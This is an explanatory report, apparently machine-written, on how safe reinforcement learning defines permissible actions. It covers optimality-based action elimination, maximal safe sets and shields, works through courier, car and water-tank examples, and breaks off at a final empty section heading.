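# Definitions of permissible actions in safe reinforcement learning and how they relate to optimality

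## What does it mean to permit an action to a learning agent?

In safe reinforcement learning, a permissible action is one that a learning agent may take. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, often while it is still learning.

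Trial and error makes this hard. An agent that starts without a model of its surroundings finds out what an action does by taking it, and some actions do damage. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone delivering a package among buildings and other aircraft, in wind that can push it off course. If the drone explores freely, trying unfamiliar actions to gather information, it may crash while learning which actions cause collisions. Learning to predict the danger does not remove the problem. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that one early method for estimating the probability of an accident needs repeated accidents (car collisions, helicopter crashes, company bankruptcies) before its estimates become useful. Such accidents do little harm in a simulator, but *SEVI* (2026) notes that on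 a physical robot, exploring close to the point of failure can break the machine or require a person to step in.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an earlier theoretical result to argue that a learning agent needs guidance from outside. The result concerns very general environments, in which a mistake may be impossible to undo. An agent that is certain to learn the best behaviour there in the long run must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including any that destroy it. Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses much narrower models, so the result does not carry over unchanged, but in those models too, someone has to say which actions the agent may try before it knows their results.

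That person need not know everything. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that crosses a room where a janitor moves at random. The designers can model the janitor's movements in advance, but the robot learns the cost of crossing each stretch of floor only by driving over it. The designers can therefore exclude unsafe behaviour first and let the robot learn the costs afterwards. How much they must exclude depends on when safety has to hold. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses "safe exploration" to mean that every intermediate version of the agent's behaviour must be safe, not only the final one.

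Researchers have called an action permissible if it is not known to rule out the best return, if it is safe, or if it belongs to a set of choices that is safe however the agent combines them. The same action can be permissible under one definition and not under another. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) starts from the definition based on optimality and notes that Junges and colleagues use the word for a different concept. Comparing these definitions requires a common vocabulary, most of which is standard.

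### States, actions and policies

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, define it as a list of five things, which in the notation used below is

M = (S, A, P, R, γ).

S is the set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. A is the set of actions, and A(s) contains those available in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. R(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s, and γ is a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

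Papers on safety vary this list. In Junges and colleagues' model, the agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) leaves rewards out of the model, because defining the probability of a disaster doesn't require them.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state:

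π(s) = a.

A randomised policy gives each available action a probability, π(a | s), and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Some authors call this a "scheduler" or "strategy". Most policies in this literature are memoryless, which means they depend only on the current state, but Heck and colleagues also allow policies that depend on the whole path so far. A permissive policy differs from a randomised one because it leaves several actions open without assigning them probabilities.

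### Return and the optimal policy

The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. If the task can go on forever, a factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. Milani Fard and Pineau note that γ can equal 1 if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. The return is then a plain sum of the rewards.

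Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy is therefore an average, or expectation:

V^π(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows π].

V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s:

V*(s) = max over π of V^π(s).

Q*(s, a) is the best expected return for an agent that takes action a first, whatever its merits, and acts as well as possible afterwards:

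Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The two quantities fit together, because V*(s) is the largest of the numbers Q*(s, a) in that state.

An optimal policy is one whose value equals V*(s) in every state. A theorem that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents as the fundamental theorem of MDPs gives a simple test for it: a deterministic policy in a finite MDP is optimal from every state exactly when it always picks an action with the highest Q*. In symbols,

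π*(s) ∈ argmax over a of Q*(s, a).

There may be several such policies, since two actions can tie for the highest expected return. At least one of these policies is always deterministic, so an agent that only maximizes expected return never needs to choose actions at random.

### Safety specification and risk

A safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen. In its simplest form, it names a set B of bad states, such as the grid cells in which the drone has hit a building. Some requirements concern a whole history rather than a single state, such as "reach the target within 30 minutes", an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers handle these by adding a small automaton to the model to track the relevant part of the history. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for a large class of such requirements and shows that the probability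 of breaking the requirement equals the probability of entering a bad state in the enlarged model. The definitions can therefore refer to bad states without losing much generality.

Risk is the probability of ever entering a bad state under a given policy. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write it as

ρ^π(s) = Pr(the agent ever enters B | it starts in s and follows π).

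A safety specification with a probability bound λ then requires, for the initial state s0,

ρ^π(s0) ≤ λ.

Setting λ = 0 requires the probability of a bad outcome to be zero, which may be impossible. A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft behave erratically enough. Notation for the bound varies. Heck and colleagues write ν, Geibel and Wysotzki write ω, and Goodall and Belardinelli equivalently require the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε.

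In finance and much of reinforcement learning, "risk" means the variability of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki use the word differently. In a chemical plant, the return corresponds to the yield, and they find it inappropriate for the same number to also account for an explosion that may kill people. Variance is also a poor measure of danger, since in their grid-world example a policy that enters the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance of return than one that reaches the goal as fast as possible.

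Risk is separate from return but is calculated in much the same way. Geibel and Wysotzki add a second signal to the model, which is 1 when the agent ends in a bad state and 0 otherwise. The risk is the expected undiscounted sum of this signal. Many problems in safe reinforcement learning can then be written as maximising the expected return V^π(s0) subject to a limit on the risk, ρ^π(s0) ≤ λ.

### An example with six policies

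The following example, made for this report, takes its structure from one by Junges and colleagues and adds rewards and another action, e. The agent starts in s0 and chooses a or b. It then either reaches the goal, which ends the episode, or arrives in s1, where it chooses c, d or e. That choice ends the episode in either the goal or the bad state. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent keeps the reward for an action whichever state follows.

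| State | Action | Reward | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | 2 | s1 with probability 0.6, goal with 0.4 |
| s0 | b | 0 | s1 with probability 0.4, goal with 0.6 |
| s1 | c | 3 | bad state with probability 0.6, goal with 0.4 |
| s1 | d | 1 | bad state with probability 0.4, goal with 0.6 |
| s1 | e | 0 | goal with certainty |

For example, a courier robot might get more reward by taking a quicker route, which may lead to a crossing, and by hurrying at that crossing. It has two choices in s0, where it picks a route, and three in s1, the crossing, so there are six deterministic policies.

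| Policy (action in s0, action in s1) | Expected return | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| (a, d) | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| (a, e) | 2.0 | 0 |
| (b, c) | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| (b, d) | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (b, e) | 0 | 0 |

In the row for (a, d), the agent collects 2 for action a. With probability 0.6 it arrives in s1 and collects another 1 for action d, so the expected return is 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. The agent reaches the bad state only if it arrives in s1, with probability 0.6, and action d then leads to the bad state, with probability 0.4, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

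We compute the optimal values in the same way, backwards from the end. In s1 the best action is c, so V*(s1) = 3. In s0, Q*(s0, a) = 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 and Q*(s0, b) = 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so a is the best first action and V*(s0) = 3.8. The optimal policy is (a, c), which is also the most likely of the six to end in the bad state. An agent that learns from reward alone will settle on this policy without making an error, because the rewards do not penalise that state.

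However, return and risk do not always rise together. The policies (a, d) and (b, c) have the same risk of 0.24, but one has more than twice the return of the other. The policy (a, e) has no risk, and its return is higher than that of any policy that begins with b.

In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, the conflict is milder. The agent moves on a six-by-six board with error states along two edges and two goals, one beside the error states and one far from them. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in an unintended direction. The policy with the highest value had an average value of 0.46 over the starting squares, but it exceeded the risk limit of 0.13 from two of them. The policy with the lowest risk stayed under the limit from every square outside the error states. Its average value was still 0.442, because the policy only sent the agent to the more distant goal from some squares.

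Geibel and Wysotzki object to handling danger through a reward penalty for entering the bad state, because the designer then does not know how large the remaining risk is. Such a penalty can also fail to select the policy the designer wants, as the six policies show. With a penalty below 5, (a, c) remains the best policy, and above 5, the best is (a, e). A designer who accepts a risk of up to 0.3 and wants a deterministic policy should choose (a, d), but no penalty makes it the best.

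Allowing randomised policies changes the answer again. Suppose the agent takes a in s0 and then, if it arrives in s1, takes c with probability 5/6 and e with probability 1/6. Its risk is 0.6 × 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is exactly the limit, and its expected return is 2 + 0.6 × 5/6 × 3 = 3.5, compared with 2.6 for (a, d). So a limit on risk can make randomisation worthwhile, whereas maximising return alone never does. Geibel and Wysotzki acknowledge that the optimal policies for their constrained problem are in general randomised, but they restrict themselves to deterministic ones for efficiency and predictable behaviour. The second reason is easy to understand here, because the randomised policy meets its limit on average, but on five out of six visits to s1 the agent takes an action that fails more often than not.

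## When is an action ruled out because it cannot lead to the best return?

The definition of permissibility based on optimality comes from work on making agents learn faster. An agent that learns by trial and error spends much of its training on actions that can never be part of the best behaviour, and it may try them repeatedly. In *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which the agent can recognise and avoid some of these actions, a property they call state-action permissibility. An earlier version of the idea appeared in a 2018 workshop paper on autonomous driving.

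Politowicz and colleagues restate the definition in two parts. An action is non-permissible in a state if it cannot lead to the optimal expected return. It is permissible if it is not known to be non-permissible. The first part translates directly into the notation introduced above:

a is non-permissible in s exactly when Q*(s, a) < V*(s).

When this holds, nothing the agent does later can make up for having chosen a. In the courier example, Q*(s0, b) is 1.2 and V*(s0) is 3.8, so b is non-permissible in s0. After b, the courier is still certain to reach the goal if it takes e whenever it arrives in s1. The definition excludes b anyway because it depends on returns, not on whether the agent completes the task.

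The second part concerns knowledge. Let N(s) be the set of actions that the agent, or its designer, knows to be non-permissible in s. The permissible actions are all the others. At the start of training N(s) may be empty, and then every action is permissible, including useless and disastrous ones. Each discovery adds an action to N(s), so the permissible set shrinks as knowledge grows. If every entry in N(s) is correct, the permissible set never loses an optimal action:

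optimal actions in s ⊆ permissible actions in s ⊆ A(s).

Q* and V* depend only on the model, but permissibility also depends on what the agent has learned. Two agents in the same environment can therefore have different permissible actions.

### Judging an action after or before taking it

Mazumder and colleagues distinguish two types of permissibility by when the verdict becomes available. Under type 1, the agent can judge an action only after taking it and seeing the next state. Under type 2, it can judge the action beforehand. Politowicz and colleagues write the two as functions that give 1 for a permissible action and 0 for a non-permissible one:

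type 1: f₁(s, a, s′) ∈ {0, 1}

type 2: f₂(s, a) ∈ {0, 1}.

In lane keeping, for example, the agent steers a simulated car whose position runs from −1 at the right edge of the road to 1 at the left edge, with 0 in the centre. A type 1 rule could compare the car's distance from the centre before and after each steering action, and label the action non-permissible if the distance grew. This rule needs no knowledge of how the car responds to steering, because the car has already moved. Politowicz and colleagues use a type 2 rule, which the agent can check before it steers. Every right turn is non-permissible when the position is below −0.5, and every left turn is non-permissible when it is above 0.5.

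Both rules rest on a designer's belief about which actions are suboptimal, and that belief may not match the definition. Politowicz and colleagues hold that turns towards the edge cannot lead to the optimal return. In their version of the task, however, the reward is 0 while the car is on the road and −200 when it leaves. A car that drifts a little further right and then recovers loses no reward, so the turn is optimal (its Q* equals V*) as long as recovery is possible. The rule does little harm here because turning back towards the centre is also optimal. In a state with only one optimal action, a mistaken rule could prevent the agent from achieving the best return.

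A type 1 verdict comes after the action, so it cannot prevent that action, but it can guide later choices. Each time the agent acts, f₁ labels the state and action 1 or 0. These labelled examples can train a classifier, a program that predicts the label of a new state and action. Before its next action, the agent runs the classifier on the current state and the action it is considering, and picks a different action if the prediction is 0. The classifier thus estimates f₂, and it can generalise to states the agent has never visited. For instance, after enough right turns near the right edge have been labelled 0, it may also predict 0 for right turns at nearby positions and speeds.

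Mazumder and colleagues built knowledge about permissibility into two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks to choose actions or estimate their value. They found that this guidance markedly sped up training.

If a learned classifier wrongly rejects an optimal action, the error can perpetuate itself, because an agent that always follows the classifier never takes the action and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a related case, in which a classifier learns which actions are inapplicable in a state, such as moving right into a closed door. The agent ignores the classifier with a fixed probability. In a maze, an agent that ignored it 75% of the time took longer to find the optimal policy because it made too little use of what the classifier had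 learned. The classifier was accurate overall and correctly predicted that moving right becomes possible once the door is open, but it was less reliable for the action of opening the door in states the agent had rarely visited.

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues, in *Learn What Not to Learn*, also add a second network to a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to eliminate suboptimal actions when each state offers a great many. They argue that in such tasks it is easier to learn which actions to avoid. But these methods need some source of labels. *Efficient Learning of High Level Plans from Play* (2023) notes that action elimination without extra supervision from the environment was still limited to tabular settings, where the problem is small enough for the agent to keep a separate entry for every state and action. There, an agent can sometimes prove that an action is suboptimal without being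 given a label.

### Proving that an action is suboptimal

The definition compares two numbers that a learning agent does not have, Q*(s, a) and V*(s). Bounds on them are enough. Suppose U(s, a) is at least as large as Q*(s, a), and L(s) is no larger than V*(s). The agent can discard a whenever U(s, a) < L(s), because then

Q*(s, a) ≤ U(s, a) < L(s) ≤ V*(s).

Suppose the courier knows the rewards and transition probabilities of a and b. All it knows about s1 is that the episode ends after one more action, with a reward between 0 and 4, so V*(s1) lies between 0 and 4. Action a is worth at least 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 2, and b is worth at most 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The courier can discard b before ever visiting s1, even though it knows only that Q*(s0, a) lies between 2 and 4.4. If rewards in s1 could be as high as 6, b could be worth up to 2.4, and it would remain permissible until the courier learned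 more.

Researchers call this method action elimination, and it is much older than the word "permissible" in this field. MacQueen (1965), in *A Modified Dynamic Programming Method for Markovian Decision Problems*, showed how to compute suitable bounds when the model is known and γ is below 1. The usual calculation, dynamic programming, starts from a guess V and improves it by looking one step ahead. Let D(s) be the change that one such step makes in state s:

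D(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)] − V(s).

MacQueen proved that the smallest and largest of these changes confine the optimal value:

V(s) + min D / (1 − γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V(s) + max D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, for example, the divisor is 0.1. If one step raises the guess by between 1 and 2 in every state, then V* is between 10 and 20 above the guess everywhere. Further steps tighten the bounds until they meet.

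MacQueen tried the method on a standard problem of deciding when to replace a car. After 25 iterations, both bounds were within 1.3% of the optimal value. The ordinary estimate, which takes essentially the same computation, was still 40.5% too low after 25 iterations and 1.1% too low after 160. *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems* (1967) used these bounds to eliminate actions permanently and reduced the computation on the same problem by at least 75%. Grinold's *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems* (1973) pointed out that linear programming and policy iteration, two other standard ways of solving such a model, also yield usable bounds with little effort.

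Elimination need not be permanent when there is no discounting. The procedure in *A Test for Nonoptimal Actions in Undiscounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* removes an action for one or more stages of the calculation, after which it may become a candidate again. Such returns stop as the calculation converges.

### Eliminating actions while learning

MacQueen's bounds require a known model. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to an agent that has to learn the model from experience. Their agent records the average reward R̂(s, a) that followed each action and the frequency P̂(s′ | s, a) of each next state. It then computes an optimistic estimate of Q*:

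U(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of U(s′, a′) + m(s, a).

The pessimistic estimate uses lower bounds in place of upper ones and subtracts the margin m(s, a). The highest pessimistic estimate in a state serves as L(s). The margin reflects how little the agent has seen:

m(s, a) = Vmax √( ln(c t² |S| |A| / δ) / n(s, a) ).

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in s, t is the total number of steps so far, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and c is a constant. Vmax is the largest possible return, and δ is the probability of error the user accepts. Even-Dar and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold at every step of learning, in which case the agent never discards an optimal action. The agent can therefore identify non-permissible actions only at a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%.

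In the courier example, suppose rewards in s1 vary from visit to visit around the averages given earlier: 3 for c, 1 for d and 0 for e. The bounds below are invented for illustration.

| Action in s1 | Early bounds on Q* | Early verdict | Later bounds on Q* | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2.2 to 3.6 | permissible | 2.7 to 3.3 | permissible |
| d | 0.4 to 1.7 | discarded | no further trials | discarded |
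| e | −2.4 to 2.4 | permissible | −0.9 to 0.9 | discarded |

At first, L(s1) is 2.2, the lower bound for c. The agent discards d, whose upper bound of 1.7 is below L(s1), and keeps e, whose upper bound is 2.4. The true value of e is lower than that of d, and the agent keeps e longer only because it has tried e less often and is less certain about its value.

The agent stops learning when, for every remaining action, the gap between the two bounds is smaller than ε(1 − γ)/2. It then chooses the action with the highest lower bound in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the resulting policy is within ε of V* in every state.

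The guarantee can require a lot of data. In a model with 20 states and 50 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and c = 5, Vmax is 100. After a billion steps, the margin for an action in a given state is down to 1 only if the agent has taken that action there about 530,000 times. Actions that are almost as good as the best one take the most data to eliminate. In the simplest case, with a single state, Even-Dar and colleagues showed that the number of trials grows roughly with the inverse square of the action's shortfall from the best, so an action with half the shortfall takes about four times as many trials. An action that ties with the best is never eliminated as long as the bounds hold.

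Even-Dar and colleagues found in experiments that elimination can save samples. One experiment models a buffer with room for five data packets, which arrive with values of 1, 20 or 150. The agent must accept or reject each packet on arrival. They compared action elimination with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q* by trial and error. Their version of Q-learning explored at random a fixed share of the time, and they reported results for 10%, the best of the shares they tried between 5% and 20%. Over 15 repetitions, the agent that eliminated actions chose near-optimal ones more often, achieved a higher value and varied less between runs. The proof does not strictly cover this experiment, because they started the upper and lower estimates close together and allowed elimination only after a period of exploration. Elimination also needed fewer samples than Q-learning in randomly generated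 models with 20 states and 50 actions per state.

### Limits of the definition

An agent that knew every non-permissible action would already have solved its task, because only actions with the highest Q* would remain in each state. The definition is therefore useful mainly while the agent knows only some of the non-permissible actions and can use it to avoid repeating some of its mistakes. The agent must still learn which of the remaining actions to take. Politowicz and colleagues make this point about their experiments, in which the agent still had to learn the optimal policy after a rule had removed some bad actions.

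Under this definition, harm also matters only if it affects the rewards. When the courier example is fully known, the definition classifies the actions as follows.

| State | Action | Q* | V* | Verdict | Probability of entering the bad state next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | 3.8 | 3.8 | permissible | 0 |
| s0 | b | 1.2 | 3.8 | non-permissible | 0 |
| s1 | c | 3 | 3 | permissible | 0.6 |
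| s1 | d | 1 | 3 | non-permissible | 0.4 |
| s1 | e | 0 | 3 | non-permissible | 0 |

Only a and c remain, and together they form the riskiest of the six policies. The definition excludes d and e because both earn less than c, even though e is the only action in s1 that never leads to the bad state.

The definition also doesn't protect the agent while it is learning. All five actions are permissible at the start, and the agent gathers evidence by taking them. If it tries each action in s1 ten times before discarding any, it will enter the bad state ten times on average, six times through c and four times through d. More experience then leads it to discard e and keep c.

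A penalty above 5 for entering the bad state would make e the only permissible action in s1. Politowicz and colleagues rely on such penalties when they extend the definition to safety.

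## When is an action ruled out because it is unsafe?

Many researchers define permitted actions without using rewards. They specify a set of bad states and rule out actions that could lead to them. Which actions are permitted depends on how many future steps the test covers. A one-step test permits an action if the next state is not bad. A recursive test permits it only if the agent can still avoid bad states forever. A probabilistic test permits it if the probability of reaching a bad state stays below a chosen bound.

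### Why checking the next state is not enough

In a simple example, a car is driving towards a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, both whole numbers. At each step the car either keeps its speed or brakes, which lowers its speed by 1, and then moves forward by the resulting speed. It crashes if the distance falls to 0 or less.

| Choice at distance 3, speed 2 | After this step | After braking on the next step |
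|---|---|---|
| keep speed | distance 1, speed 2 | distance 0, speed 1: crash |
| brake | distance 2, speed 1 | distance 2, speed 0: stopped |

Keeping speed passes the one-step test because the car is still at distance 1 afterwards. By then it is moving too fast to stop in time, although it could have avoided the crash by braking immediately.

Looking two steps ahead is enough in this case, but not when the car is faster. At distance 55 and speed 10, keeping speed takes the car to distance 45. Even if it then brakes at every step, it travels 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 and hits the wall on the ninth braking step. Braking at distance 55 would have prevented the crash, but only a test that looks at least ten steps ahead would rule out keeping speed there.

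Short tests remain in use because they need less knowledge of the environment. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, note that probabilistic logic shielding, which works without a complete model, typically looks only one or a few steps ahead. They extend it by learning to estimate the probability that an option, a course of action lasting several steps, will finish safely. In navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than the step-by-step version did, and the agent performed equally well.

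### The maximal safe set

The recursive test needs the set of states from which the agent can stay out of trouble indefinitely. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, in each of them, the agent has an action after which every possible next state is also in the set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define the maximal safe set Ω* as the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no bad states. In a state s of Ω*, the safe actions are

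A_safe(s) = {a ∈ A(s) : every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 lies in Ω*}.

This looks circular, since a state belongs to Ω* only if the agent can move from it to other states in Ω*. In a finite model, however, a simple procedure finds the set. It starts with all states that are not bad, Ω₀ = S \ B, and repeatedly deletes those in which no action is sure to stay inside:

Ωₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Ωₖ : for some a ∈ A(s), every possible next state lies in Ωₖ}.

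When a round deletes no states, the remaining states are Ω*. In Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, the algorithm then makes one more pass over these states to collect the safe actions in each.

Suppose the car's speed is at most 3. The first round deletes distance 1 at speed 2, and distances 1 and 2 at speed 3, because the car crashes immediately even if it brakes. The second round deletes distance 3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which the first round deleted. The third round deletes nothing. In general, a car at speed v is in Ω* exactly when its distance exceeds v(v − 1)/2, the distance it covers while braking to a stop. Keeping speed at distance 3 and speed 2 is unsafe because it leads to distance 1 at speed 2, although it doesn't cause an immediate crash.

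In the courier example, Ω₀ consists of s0, s1 and the goal. The goal ends the episode, so the agent is safe once it arrives. In s1, action e is certain to reach the goal, and in s0 both actions lead either to s1 or to the goal. The first round therefore deletes nothing:

Ω* = {s0, s1, goal}, A_safe(s0) = {a, b}, A_safe(s1) = {e}.

Actions c and d are unsafe because either can lead to the bad state. This leaves two of the six policies, (a, e) and (b, e), both with a risk of 0. The definition based on optimality permitted only a and c when applied to the fully known example. The safety test also permits a, but in s1 it permits e instead of c. Because it ignores rewards, it permits b as well, which earns less than a.

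Without action e, every action in s1 could lead to the bad state, so the first round would delete s1. The second round would delete s0, since both a and b could lead to s1. The courier would then have no safe action at the start, even though the policy (b, d) reaches the goal with probability 0.84. The one-step test would permit both a and b in s0, but a courier that reached s1 would have no permitted action there.

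The recursive test makes no distinction between a transition with probability 0.6 and one with probability one in a million, so designers need to know only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. But a single very unlikely transition can rule out an action, and sometimes every action.

### Why the set is unique and its actions combine safely

There is only one largest controlled-invariant set without bad states. Any union of such sets also has no bad states, and it is controlled-invariant because each state still has the action that kept the agent inside its original set. The union of all such sets is therefore the largest one.

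The deletion procedure finds the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no bad states. It never deletes a state that belongs to a controlled-invariant set without bad states, because such a state always has an action that leads only to states in that set. The states left after the last round also form a controlled-invariant set.

Any policy that uses only safe actions is safe if the agent starts in Ω*. Each safe action leads to another state in Ω*, where at least one safe action is available, and Ω* contains no bad states. The agent therefore stays safe even if it chooses among safe actions at random, changes its policy halfway through an episode or picks ones that earn little reward. This guarantee suits a learning agent, whose policy changes constantly and is often poor at first.

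The set of safe actions, A_safe, is also as large as it can be. Oh and colleagues prove that if a memoryless policy sometimes takes an action outside A_safe in some state of Ω*, an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy fails with positive probability. Such an action may take the agent out of Ω*, and from outside no memoryless policy is certain to avoid failure. If one were, the states from which it was safe would form a controlled-invariant set, and adding them to Ω* would produce a larger one, but Ω* is already the largest.

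### Accepting a small probability of failure

When no action is entirely safe, designers can accept some risk. The 2025 overview *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls an action safe if the smallest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps, once the agent has taken the action, is at most ε. If ρ_min(s′) is the lowest risk that any policy achieves from s′ over the remaining steps, the condition is

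Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ_min(s′) ≤ ε.

The time limit h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without it, the test would often be almost as strict as the recursive one, because an accident that has a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

With ε = 0.4, the courier may take d or e in s1, but not c. In s0 it may take either action, since it can still choose e later and bring the risk to 0. With ε = 0 and no time limit, the condition permits the same actions as the recursive test. For bounds above zero, the argument about combining actions no longer holds, because a policy can exceed the bound even if each of its actions passes the test.

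### Shields

A shield enforces such a test while the agent learns and acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning from other kinds of control system, where engineers already used them. They compute the shield before training, from the safety specification and an abstraction, which is a coarse, finite description of how the environment can respond to each action. The specification and abstraction define a game in which the environment may always choose the worst response the abstraction allows. The agent wins if it never enters a bad state. The states from which it can always win form the game's maximal safe set, which game theorists call the winning region.

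In one example, a controller must learn to heat a 100-litre water tank efficiently. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litres flow out per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. A shield forbids the controller to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. A test that looked only one step ahead would allow the controller to open the valve at 94 litres, and by the time the water neared the top, the wear rule would prevent the controller from closing it.

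Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to be correct and to interfere minimally. A shield is correct if every run of the shielded agent satisfies the safety specification and the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. It interferes minimally if it blocks an action only when that action could lead to a violation that the agent might be unable to prevent later. A shield that blocked everything except one safe action in each state would be correct but would not interfere minimally.

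They prove that their shields meet both requirements. To show minimal interference, they construct an environment for each blocked action that fits the abstraction and all observations so far. In that environment, the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does next. The available information doesn't rule out that this is the real environment, so the shield has to block the action.

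Both guarantees therefore depend on the abstraction. The shield may block harmless actions if the abstraction includes responses that never occur, and correctness can fail if it leaves out a response that does. Once the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game counts as won, so the shield stops restricting the agent. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable.

Robotics researchers more often speak of a safety filter. Oh and colleagues call a filter φ perfect if, in every state of Ω*, it satisfies

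φ(s, a) ∈ A_safe(s) for every action a, and φ(s, a) = a whenever a ∈ A_safe(s).

These conditions correspond to correctness and minimal interference. They prove that an agent using such a filter can still learn to achieve the highest return of any safe policy. Heck and colleagues restate the two requirements for whole policies and confirm that a shield can meet both when the bound on risk is zero, but not always when it is higher.

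A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. According to the overview, pre-shielding is simple when the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates pre-shielding for a family of grid worlds with software that writes the model, computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a list of the actions it may take.

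Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, but it complicates learning. When the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward received for its replacement. In both cases, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The overview recommends assigning the reward to the executed action.

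### What shields achieve and what they require

The overview reports two experiments with a simulated delivery drone. In the first, a second drone tries to collide with it, and a pre-shield applies the recursive test. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task in far less time than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward after many collisions. The shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone, so the result doesn't show that shields speed up learning in general.

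In the second experiment, wind pushes the drone off course with 5% probability, and the shield limits the probability of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a limit of 0, the drone flew around a building and ended with a lower reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it passed between the buildings but stayed slightly farther from them. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of 0. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training.

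Shields can also slow learning. According to the overview, an agent may learn something general from visiting unsafe states, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy. Computation is also a constraint, because the backward search for dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the model, though designers can shrink the model by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Existing methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Alechina and Logan note that the size of a shield can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the logical formula that states the safety requirement.

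A shield's most basic drawback is that it depends on the accuracy of its model. It can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that the drone's camera recognises an obstacle. Some recent methods build the model or the safe set from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, making pessimistic assumptions where the estimates are uncertain. For the shield in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the designer must still supply a small initial set of states in which the agent can remain with high probability at each step. The shield adopts a larger set only after that set has been certified on a separate batch of data.

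### Learning which actions are unsafe

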